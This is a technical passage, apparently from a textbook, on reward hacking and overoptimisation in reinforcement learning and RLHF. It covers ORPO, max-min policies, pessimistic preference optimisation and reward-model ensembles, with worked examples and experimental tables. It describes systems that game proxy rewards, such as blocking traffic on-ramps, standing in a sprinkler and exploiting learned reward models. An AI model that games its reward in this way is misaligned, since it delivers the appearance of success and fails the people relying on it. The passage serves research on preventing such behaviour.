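In larger problems the path turns many times, and the proxy rises more slowly after each turn. A fall in true reward therefore becomes more likely as optimisation continues. It is also more likely when the angle is wider.

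Karwowski and colleagues found overoptimisation in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, which covered grid worlds, trees and environments with random transitions. They made ten proxies for each true reward by blending it in different proportions with another random reward. The 19.3% is an average over proxies that ranged from nearly perfect to nearly unrelated, so it does not estimate how often real proxies fail. Overoptimisation was less severe for agents that gave most weight to immediate rewards.

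### Stopping before any candidate reward falls

Suppose designers know that the angle is at most $\theta$. They can then stop training at the first step where

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R)-J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\|\mu_{\pi_{i+1}}-\mu_{\pi_i}\|}\;<\;\sin\theta\;\|\tilde R\|.$$

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance, and $\|\tilde R\|$ is the length of the proxy reward vector. Once the gain is this slow, the next step would lower at least one reward within angle $\theta$ of the proxy.

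In the example, the arrow has length 2.16. The proxy rises by 2.16 per unit of distance before the turn and by 1.41 after it. Since 1.41/2.16 is the sine of 41°, designers should continue to C if they are sure the angle between the true reward and the proxy is below 41°, and otherwise stop at the edge. If B and C are equally good under the true reward, that angle is exactly 41°, and C is better under any reward closer to the proxy.

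If the rate of gain never increases along the path, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point on it. The rule prevented overoptimisation in every experiment, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Continuing past the stopping point would have lowered one reward in the set while raising most of the others. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding overoptimisation is essential. They also suggest using the stopping point as a signal to collect more evidence about the true reward.

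The policy with the highest worst-case reward may not lie on the training path. If the proxy reward vector has length 1, this policy maximises proxy return minus $\tan\theta$ times the policy's perpendicular distance from the line along that vector.

One weakness of this approach is that the angle doesn't depend on how people normally behave. A proxy that is accurate in every ordinary situation can still be at a wide angle to the true reward if it is wrong in thousands of bizarre ones.

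### Defining reward hacking by correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this weakness by weighting each state-action pair by how often the reference policy visits it. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, weighted this way, is $r > 0$. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes proxies that were never sensible, such as the negative of the true reward. The reference policy also gives a natural threshold, since designers would have been better off keeping it if the optimised system does worse. Earlier definitions were harder to apply. One counted a proxy as safe only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. Another limited the proxy's error in every state, but realistic proxies can be wrong by any amount in states that people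 rarely reach.

They tested the definition in five environments:

- The first is the traffic simulation in which the system blocked the on-ramps.
- In a simulated pandemic, the system sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- In a simulation of diabetes patients, the system gives insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
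- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered.
- In RLHF, the training of language models on human feedback, the proxy is a small reward model and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but maximising the proxy lowered the true reward below the reference policy's.

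### The bound and ORPO

Write $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ for the standard deviations of the proxy and true reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy minus $r$ times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. The difference's average under a new policy can't exceed its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Rearranging gives the bound.

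Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the expression in brackets. If the result is above zero, the policy is certain to beat the reference policy. Designers who know $r$ can therefore recognise success without observing the true reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the result will be above zero.

ORPO differs from the usual KL penalty by using the chi-squared divergence and by comparing how often the policies visit each situation, not just which actions they take there. In the diabetes simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a bound like theirs. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives a single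 answer, but they are likely to differ for systems that hold long conversations or use tools.

ORPO can't compute visit frequencies directly in a large environment, so it trains another network, a discriminator, to classify which of the two policies produced a given state-action pair. The log-odds of a perfect discriminator equal the logarithm of the density ratio. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy.

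The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and diabetes in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | ORPO | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
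| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

In traffic and diabetes, ORPO achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic it achieved only 11%. The RLHF column has no entry for the true reward because enough optimisation could exploit the larger reward model too.

Comparing visit frequencies seems to matter more than the choice of divergence. A KL penalty on visit frequencies scored −48.9 in the diabetes task, almost as good as ORPO. In the pandemic task, a variant that compared only the states visited did better with KL than with chi-squared. In RLHF, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which designers normally couldn't do.

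### Deriving the exact worst case

ORPO's bound is valid but not tight. Liu and colleagues instead calculate the lowest true return a policy could get under any reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy, and then look for the policy that maximises this worst-case return.

Let $P$ and $R$ be the proxy and the true reward, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. If their correlation is $r$, we can write

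$$R=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,E,$$

where $E$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$. The adversary is free to choose any such $E$. We can split the density ratio in the same way:

$$L=1+mP+W.$$

Here $m$ is the new policy's average normalised proxy reward, and $W$ has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with $P$. The variance of $L$ is the chi-squared divergence, so the variance of $W$ is $\chi^2-m^2$.

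The policy's true return is the average of $L\times R$ under the reference policy. Most of the terms vanish because their factors are uncorrelated, which leaves $rm$ plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the average of $W\times E$. The adversary makes that average as low as possible by choosing $E$ to be proportional to $-W$. The planner's problem is therefore

$$\max_\pi\; r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})-m^2}.$$

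Liu and colleagues reach the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. The set of allowed rewards isn't convex, so they also have to show that their solution is the global minimum. They note that the adversary's remaining choices form a sphere, and a linear function on a sphere has no local minimum other than the global one.

Dividing the formula by $r$ gives the penalty a weight of $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$. If $r$ is the cosine of an angle $\theta$, this weight is $\tan\theta$. So the formula has the same form as the one for the best policy in the geometric approach, but it measures distances from the reference policy and weights each pair by how often that policy visits it.

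Like the KL penalty, this penalty stands in for an adversary, but here the adversary's limits come from a quantity that designers might estimate. The limit on variance applies to the whole task, so the adversary can't make every state as bad as possible at once.

### The three-action example

Under the reference policy, the proxy has mean 0.12 and standard deviation 0.41, so the normalised scores of A, B and C are −0.29, 2.16 and 7.08. With only three actions and $r=0.7$, just two true rewards satisfy all the conditions. Measured in standard deviations of true reward from the reference average, they are:

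| Candidate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is best | −0.32 | 3.18 | −0.04 |
| C is best | −0.10 | −0.15 | 9.95 |

The next table compares four policies under these rewards. The guarantee is the lower of the two returns.

| Policy | Probability of A, B, C | If B is best | If C is best | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose C | 0, 0, 1 | −0.04 | 9.95 | −0.04 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 2.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
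| ORPO | 0, 0.65, 0.35 | 2.07 | 3.34 | 2.07 |
| Max-min | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |

The max-min policy has no penalty. Its density ratios are 0, 8.3 and 25, which are 8.3 times the proxy scores of 0, 1 and 3. Because the density ratio is a linear function of the proxy, $W$ is zero, and an error that is uncorrelated with the proxy can't lower the policy's average reward. The quantilizer raises the probabilities of B and C by the same factor, although C's proxy score is three times B's, so it gets less reward than the max-min policy if C is best.

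ORPO chooses C more often than the max-min policy does because its penalty includes the harmless part of the divergence, $m^2$, as well as the part the adversary can exploit. It therefore gets a higher proxy reward but a weaker guarantee.

The max-min policy is the same for every correlation up to 0.88, and above that it always chooses C. A planner who thought both candidates equally likely would always choose C even at $r=0.7$, because C's reward averages 4.95 across the two. In this example, the max-min policy gives up more than half of the expected reward in exchange for robustness.

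### Higher worst-case scores, and often lower true reward

Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments. They also retrained ORPO with a much better discriminator, except in RLHF, which doesn't need one. Each cell in the table gives the true reward followed by the worst-case reward, on a scale where the reference policy scores zero.

| Environment | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-min |
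|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 / −19,600 | 10.26 / −13,500 | 12.70 / −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 / −5,310,000 | 1.18 / −4,460,000 | 1.25 / −63 |
| Diabetes | 6,000 / −27.5 | 6,300 / −8.8 | 6,300 / −1.7 |
| RLHF | 8.30 / −1.84 | not needed | 5.38 / −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 / −1.51 | 4.00 / −1.09 | 4.56 / −1.37 |

The max-min policy had a better worst case than the original ORPO in all five environments, often by a very large margin. Its true reward was higher than ORPO's in the pandemic and diabetes simulations, but about a quarter lower in the traffic and tomato environments and about a third lower in RLHF. It still beat the reference policy in all five. In RLHF, it also earned more true reward than a policy trained on the average of five small reward models.

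The comparison of true rewards gives ORPO a slight advantage, because its recommended settings came from experiments that used the true reward, while Liu and colleagues tuned their own method only on worst-case scores.

### Limiting the adversary to known features

An adversary that can choose any reward correlated with the proxy may choose one that nobody would want. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried an adversary limited to weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. In traffic, the features were speed, acceleration and the distance between cars.

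This linear version of max-min earned a true reward of 16.46 in traffic, almost as much as ORPO, and 3.65 in the pandemic, the highest of any method. Against the limited adversary, its worst cases were 0.20 and 0.65, both above the reference policy's zero. Every other method had a negative worst case on this test.

They then gave the adversary the features of the true reward, including some that the proxy had left out. The linear policy's worst case fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic. Ordinary max-min did better in traffic, at −0.06, but scored only −1.11 in the pandemic, where the linear policy still had the best worst case. The limit on the adversary can therefore exclude the very concerns that the designers forgot.

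Designers can also use the adversary's weights to see where a policy is vulnerable. In the pandemic environment, the worst reward for the original ORPO policy put a weight of 0.95 on political cost, the feature missing from the proxy. The weight was zero for the ordinary max-min policy because that policy incurred no political cost.

The method needs a good list of features, which may require expert knowledge. Liu and colleagues didn't use the linear version for the diabetes task because they couldn't tell which health measures to combine. The RLHF rewards had only one feature, and the tomato reward didn't divide naturally into features.

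### Is the worst-case score a fair test?

The method is trained to maximise worst-case reward, so it should do well on that measure. Its large worst-case improvements are evidence that the training had some effect, but not that the adversary's rewards are realistic.

Training also didn't solve the max-min problem. Every reward in the set gives the reference policy an average of exactly zero, so the best possible worst case is at least zero. The max-min policy's worst case was negative in all five environments, so imitating the reference policy would have given a better guarantee. In the traffic, pandemic and diabetes environments, training started from a copy of the reference policy. Either the optimisation moved away from a better solution or the estimates behind the scores were wrong.

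In traffic, a policy trained for $r=0.3$ had a better worst case at $r=0.9$ than the policy trained for $r=0.9$, scoring −22 compared with −9,330.

Liu and colleagues also tested the traffic and pandemic policies on more than the single worst reward. They sampled 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlations and compared the policies' average rewards. Ordinary max-min had high averages and low variance over a wide range of correlations, and the linear version did best at some of them. The differences between methods shrank as the correlation fell. This test is better evidence of robustness than the worst-case score, although the sampled rewards still had to satisfy the same correlation condition.

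### How well can anyone estimate the density ratio?

The extreme scores depend on density ratios that are very hard to measure. Taken at face value, ORPO's worst-case score of −19,600 in traffic implies an average density ratio of about 420 million. The discriminator learned from batches of 40,000 steps, which are too small to distinguish an event that happens once in a million steps from one that happens once in a hundred million.

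With ORPO's original code, the discriminator's loss in traffic stayed near 1.4, roughly what it would be if the discriminator always gave even odds, so the discriminator had learned almost nothing. Liu and colleagues brought the loss below 0.2 by training it for longer. They also proved that the error in the density ratio shrinks at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of samples grows. At that rate, halving the error could take 16 times as much data.

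Better estimates improved ORPO's worst case in all four environments where it used a discriminator, but lowered its true reward in the traffic and tomato environments. A tighter penalty can also stop the policy from making beneficial changes.

### What if the correlation is wrong?

Liu and colleagues tried nine values of the correlation $r$, from 0.1 to 0.9, and generally chose the one with the best worst-case score. This doesn't reveal the real correlation, because a higher $r$ gives the adversary less freedom and so automatically improves the worst case for any policy with a positive proxy gain.

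The choice of $r$ made a large difference. In the traffic environment, only $r=0.3$ and $r=0.4$ gave policies with more true reward than the reference policy. Across the four environments other than RLHF, the max-min policy did worse than the reference policy at 23 of the 36 settings, which is reward hacking by the definition above. ORPO did worse than the reference policy at 21 of 36 settings, although its settings covered only a narrow range of penalties.

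In theory, setting $r$ too low should make a policy too cautious but not harmful. But at $r=0.1$ the max-min policy did worse than the reference policy in all four environments. This is further evidence that the training was at fault, not just the choice of correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value of 0.3 or 0.4, but that range worked badly in the pandemic and diabetes simulations.

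Designers could instead obtain true rewards for a sample of ordinary behaviour, estimate the correlation and use the lower end of its confidence interval. This works poorly when rare actions matter. If C's true reward is −7 and the proxy is right about A and B, the real correlation is −0.40. But C has about a 60% chance of never appearing in a sample of 50 decisions under the reference policy. Without C, the sample would nearly always show a perfect correlation, and the planner would always choose C.

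### Actions the reference policy never takes

An action that the reference policy never takes will not appear in any sample of that policy's behaviour, however large. The correlation therefore places no limit on the action's true reward, and the adversary can make it arbitrarily low. A policy that takes the action with even a tiny probability has no guaranteed minimum true reward.

In theory this is also a protection, because the density ratio is infinite and the planner will avoid the action. In practice, the protection depends on whether the discriminator detects that the action is new. In the traffic simulation, the original ORPO policy spent about 0.04% of its time on state-action pairs that the better discriminator marked as unvisited, while the max-min policies spent none. In the pandemic and diabetes simulations, the discriminator marked nothing as unvisited for any policy. Liu and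 colleagues think it may have failed to detect rare events.

The worst-case scores in the earlier table leave out unvisited pairs, since one such pair would make a policy's score minus infinity. For the tomato game, Liu and colleagues also give a formula that assigns these pairs the lowest reward considered feasible. The better-trained ORPO has a higher worst-case score than max-min on visited pairs (−1.09 compared with −1.37), but it spends about three times as much of its time on unvisited ones. Under this formula, max-min scores higher only if the lowest feasible reward is below about −13,500, which seems implausible for this game.

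"Unvisited" here means only that a pair didn't appear in 1,000 sampled runs. The reference policy takes a random action 10% of the time, so it could in principle reach those pairs. The problem is harder in settings such as scientific research, where the most useful plans may be ones nobody has tried. A planner that relies on this guarantee has to reject every untried plan until designers find other evidence about its true reward.

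## Pessimism about learned reward models

For language models, most of the evidence about the true reward comes from people who compare pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons and use it to score any answer, including kinds that nobody has compared. Pessimism means lowering the scores that the comparisons leave uncertain before optimising for them.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

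The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every answer $a$ to a prompt has a reward $R(a)$, and that the chance of someone preferring $a$ to $b$ depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}.$$

A difference of 1 means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. To fit this model, developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

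The comparisons determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so no amount of comparison data can determine how good an answer is in absolute terms.

Developers often draw both answers in a comparison from the reference policy, so rare answers seldom appear. In the three-action example, the reference policy takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so 100 comparisons include about 16 between A and B and about two between A and C. Suppose B wins 12 of its 16 against A, and C wins both of its two. The best fit puts B 1.10 above A but, because C never lost, puts C infinitely far above A.

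A real network would give C a finite score, but that score would depend mostly on how the network extrapolates. Optimisation then makes C more common because its score is high, as in extremal Goodhart.

### Planning against every reward that fits

A pessimist can replace the single best fit with a confidence set, which contains every reward function that explains the comparisons nearly as well. Let $\ell(R)$ be the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices, which is larger when $R$ fits worse, and let $\hat R$ be the best fit. The planner then solves

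$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R:\;\ell(R)\le \ell(\hat R)+c}\;\big[J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)\big],$$

where $c$ sets the size of the confidence set and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline policy.

Without the baseline, the adversary could lower the reward of every answer by the same amount without fitting the data any worse. Every policy's worst-case reward would then be as low as the permitted range allowed. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels this shift. The choice of baseline can still affect the result, as the choice of zero point always can in maximin.

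The table applies this to the 100 comparisons above, with $c=2$ and always choosing A as the baseline.

| Policy | Worst-case advantage over A |
|---|---|
| Always choose C | −0.54 |
| Always choose B | 0.02 |
| B with probability 0.76, C with probability 0.24 | 0.35 |

C has the better record, but it rests on only two comparisons, so a reward function that puts C below A still fits them fairly well. The mixture does best because the adversary is allowed only a limited total misfit, which it has to split between B and C.

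The set is easy to search when there are three actions. For a language model, the adversary would have to search all the networks that fit the data, and repeat the search each time the policy changed. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) note that earlier methods of this kind either assumed linear rewards or had no practical implementation.

### How the adversary turns into an imitation loss

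Liu, Lu and colleagues found a way to avoid the search. They first replace the fixed limit on misfit with a price, so that the adversary can choose any reward function but pays for fitting the data badly:

$$\max_\pi\min_R\Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[R]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\ell(R)\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is an average over the comparisons, $\tau$ is the strength of the usual KL penalty, and a larger $\eta$ makes the adversary's objective put more weight on lowering the policy's reward and less on fitting the data.

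Next they swap the order, so that the adversary moves first. For a given $R$, the best reply is the reference policy tilted exponentially by the reward, $\pi_R(a)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)e^{R(a)/\tau}/Z_R$, where $Z_R$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best value of the reward minus the KL penalty is then $\tau\log Z_R$. Rearranging the formula for the policy gives

$$R(a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi_R(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\tau\log Z_R.$$

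Each reward function therefore corresponds to a policy, and we can search over policies instead. When we substitute this expression, the terms in $Z_R$ cancel. Apart from a constant, what remains is

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\ell\Big(\tau\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)-\eta\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\log\pi(a)]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The second is an imitation loss, which is small when the policy gives high probability to the baseline's answers. If the baseline consists of the preferred answers in the dataset, this is the ordinary loss for training a model on good examples. The calculation no longer includes an adversary, so developers only have to add the imitation loss to DPO. The combined method is called Regularized Preference Optimization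 (RPO).

An example with three answers shows why the extra term helps. The true rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data is one comparison in which $a$ beat $b$. DPO's loss depends on the ratio of the probabilities of $b$ and $a$, so it is lowest whenever $b$ has probability zero. A policy that splits its probability equally between $a$ and $c$ therefore has the same loss as one that always chooses $a$. Adding the imitation term favors the policy that always chooses $a$, because the term keeps falling until $a$ has probability 1.

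The theory guarantees that if the data covers a policy well, RPO's shortfall from that policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The experiments used two series of language models with about 7 billion parameters. On 150 test prompts per series, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time in one series and 54% in the other, which could easily be due to chance. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% in one series and from 15.4% to 15.5% in the other. RPO also kept the probability of the preferred answers higher during training, but its added term rewards this directly, so the higher probability is weak evidence that the model's answers are better.

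### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Swapping the order of the adversary and the planner requires, roughly, that any blend of two candidate reward functions is also a candidate. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, object that language models don't satisfy the corresponding condition on policies, and prove that adding an imitation loss to DPO can fail when that condition doesn't hold. They attribute this failure to the KL penalty, which they consider too weak to account for uncertainty in the reward.

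Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error under a new policy is at most 0.5 times the square root of $1+\chi^2$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference policy. This bound is 1.7 for always choosing B and 5 for always choosing C. The chi-squared divergence, unlike KL divergence, therefore measures how far accuracy on the training distribution carries over to another policy.

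Their algorithm changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses $\tau\log L$ as the reward implied by a density ratio $L$, chi-squared preference optimisation uses

$$\tau\,(L+\log L).$$

This corresponds to a chi-squared penalty plus a KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty supplies the pessimism, and the KL penalty keeps every probability above zero so that each answer's reward can be recovered from the policy.

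Here the density ratio grows roughly linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it can grow exponentially. In the three-action example with proxy scores of 0, 1 and 3, the ideal policy at $\tau=1$ chooses C 3% of the time, compared with 15% under KL alone. Halving $\tau$ raises the first figure to 5% and the second to 72%.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to compete with a given policy grows in proportion to that policy's $1+\chi^2$, which is 11 for always choosing B and 100 for always choosing C. Plain DPO needs enough data for the worst-covered policy, so it may need as many comparisons to match B as to match C. They conclude that overoptimisation is partly due to existing algorithms, which don't make the best use of the comparisons they have.

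The guarantee is a better guide to how the need for data grows than to how much data is enough. Its bound on the shortfall contains a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of possible rewards. For a range of 5, this factor is about 22,000. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which it is hard to tell how much better an answer is when it nearly always wins. The ideal penalty strength also depends on quantities that designers can't observe.

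Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, also argue that models trained on a fixed set of preferences are unreliable outside it. They prove that certain pessimistic objectives are robust to overoptimisation and propose two practical algorithms for them, P3O and PRPO. Ahmed, Wang and Wang optimise DPO against the worst reward in a set that depends on the data and show that developers can get the resulting policy by fine-tuning an existing DPO model.

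### Three rules for an ensemble

Instead of searching a confidence set, developers can train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat them as a small sample from it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

- The mean is not pessimistic, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can still raise its average. It is also the rule behind the five-model baseline that the max-min policy beat in RLHF.
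- The minimum protects against overrating as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.
- The mean minus a multiple of the variance penalises answers on which the models disagree.

The models' scores can be compared only if they share a zero point. If one model adds 10 to its score for every answer to a prompt, it fits the data equally well, but its score will rarely be the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

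Taking the minimum for each answer separately also gives the adversary more power than a confidence set does, because the adversary can choose a different model for each answer. Suppose one model scores two answers 3 and −1, and another scores them −1 and 3. Both minimums are −1, but a policy that picks the answers equally often earns 1 on average under either model.

### One formula behind the three rules

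Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one adversary. Let $p$ be the distribution of possible rewards for a single answer, such as the scores from an ensemble with equal weights. The adversary replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ and pays for the KL divergence between them:

$$\tilde R=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

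A larger $\tau$ means a higher price and a weaker adversary. Setting the derivative to zero gives $Q(r)\propto p(r)e^{-r/\tau}$, which shifts probability towards low scores. For this $Q$,

$$\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)=-\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\tau}].$$

The first term on the right cancels the average reward, which leaves

$$\tilde R=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

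As $\tau$ grows, changing the distribution becomes too expensive and the formula approaches the mean. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, the lowest score dominates the average of the exponentials and the formula approaches the minimum. In between, we can expand it as

$$\tilde R=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\tau^2}-\cdots,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores and $\kappa_3$, their third central moment, measures skew. For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero. The variance rule is therefore exact for normal scores if the variance has a weight of $1/(2\tau)$, and otherwise it cuts the series short.

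Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 3 and the other two give it −1. The mean score is 2.2, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 2.56.

| $\tau$ | Probability the adversary gives to −1 | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | above 0.99 | −0.60 | −2.92 |
| 0.1 | above 0.99 | −0.84 | −10.6 |

At $\tau=1$, the adversary lowers the average score to −0.73 and incurs a penalty of 1.27, for a total of 0.54. The variance rule is close to the exact formula when the adversary is weak. At $\tau=0.25$, where the adversary is stronger, the rule gives −2.92, which is below every model's score. This happens because the rule treats the scores as a bell curve, and a strong adversary shifts weight into the part of the lower tail that lies below all the actual scores.

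Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because five or ten scores are too few to estimate skew. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71%. They also suggest correcting for skew in larger ensembles, but the corrections help only against a weak adversary. At $\tau=1$, the next term in the series moves the estimate from 0.92 to −0.10, which is further from the correct value of 0.54. The exact formula needs no corrections and can't fall below the lowest score, although a single low score has a large effect on it when $\tau$ is small.

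Hahami and colleagues say an advantage of the formula is that it sets the weight on the variance, which developers previously had to tune. It does so because they use the same $\tau$ for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since how far a policy should move and how much to distrust a reward model are separate questions.

Choosing the pessimistic formula is a decision to guard against reward hacking, and uncertainty alone doesn't justify it. Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula from the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, in which $e^{r/\tau}$ measures the evidence for an answer. Averaging this evidence over the possible rewards gives $+\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\tau}]$, which is never below the mean. The disagreement that lowered the example answer's score to 0.54 now raises it to 2.78 at $\tau=1$.

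### How well ensembles work

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and five small proxies. They also repeated the test with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single model, ensembles improved the final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

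With reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty. Eliminating it with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models for each task and model size. These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but pairs from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

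Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run. In a summarisation task, the largest ensemble from different runs beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one run and 85.3% for a single reward model. Averaging the models' scores and combining them more pessimistically gave similar results, though taking the minimum was generally worse than the other rules. Using models that make different mistakes apparently mattered more than combining their scores cautiously.

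Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) covers designs that need less, in which the models share most of their network and differ only in their final layers or in small added modules. It also describes averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. Hahami and colleagues point out that averaging removes the disagreement between models that a pessimistic rule needs.

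### Best-of-N with a measure of unfamiliarity

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in some cases best-of-$N$ sampling falls short of the best policy by at least about $0.17\sqrt N$ times the reward model's typical error under the reference policy. With 512 sampled answers, this bound is nearly four times the typical error.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the score of unfamiliar answers without using an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the language model. The network predicts well on answers like those it was trained on and badly on others, so its squared error serves as a measure of uncertainty. They subtract this error from the answer's score, whereas researchers in reinforcement learning have long added such errors as a bonus to make agents explore new situations.

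They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 answers per question. They trained the small network only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Each cell gives the peak accuracy in percent, then the accuracy at 512 answers.

| Test | Reward model | Uncertainty score alone | Both combined |
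|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combined score prevented most of the decline and reached a higher peak. On the other two tests, the uncertainty score alone did better than the combined score. Choosing by uncertainty alone means picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's rating of its quality. This worked better because the reward model had become so unreliable there that its scores did more harm than good. The best weight for the penalty therefore depends on how unreliable the reward model is, which designers may not know for a new kind of question.

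Yu and colleagues also tried predicting the features of a random network, the usual choice in exploration, instead of the reward model's. This worked much worse, with at most 74.9% accuracy at 512 answers. In another experiment, larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but selected worse answers. Yu and colleagues think this is because the larger predictors also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well, so their errors no longer showed which answers were unfamiliar.

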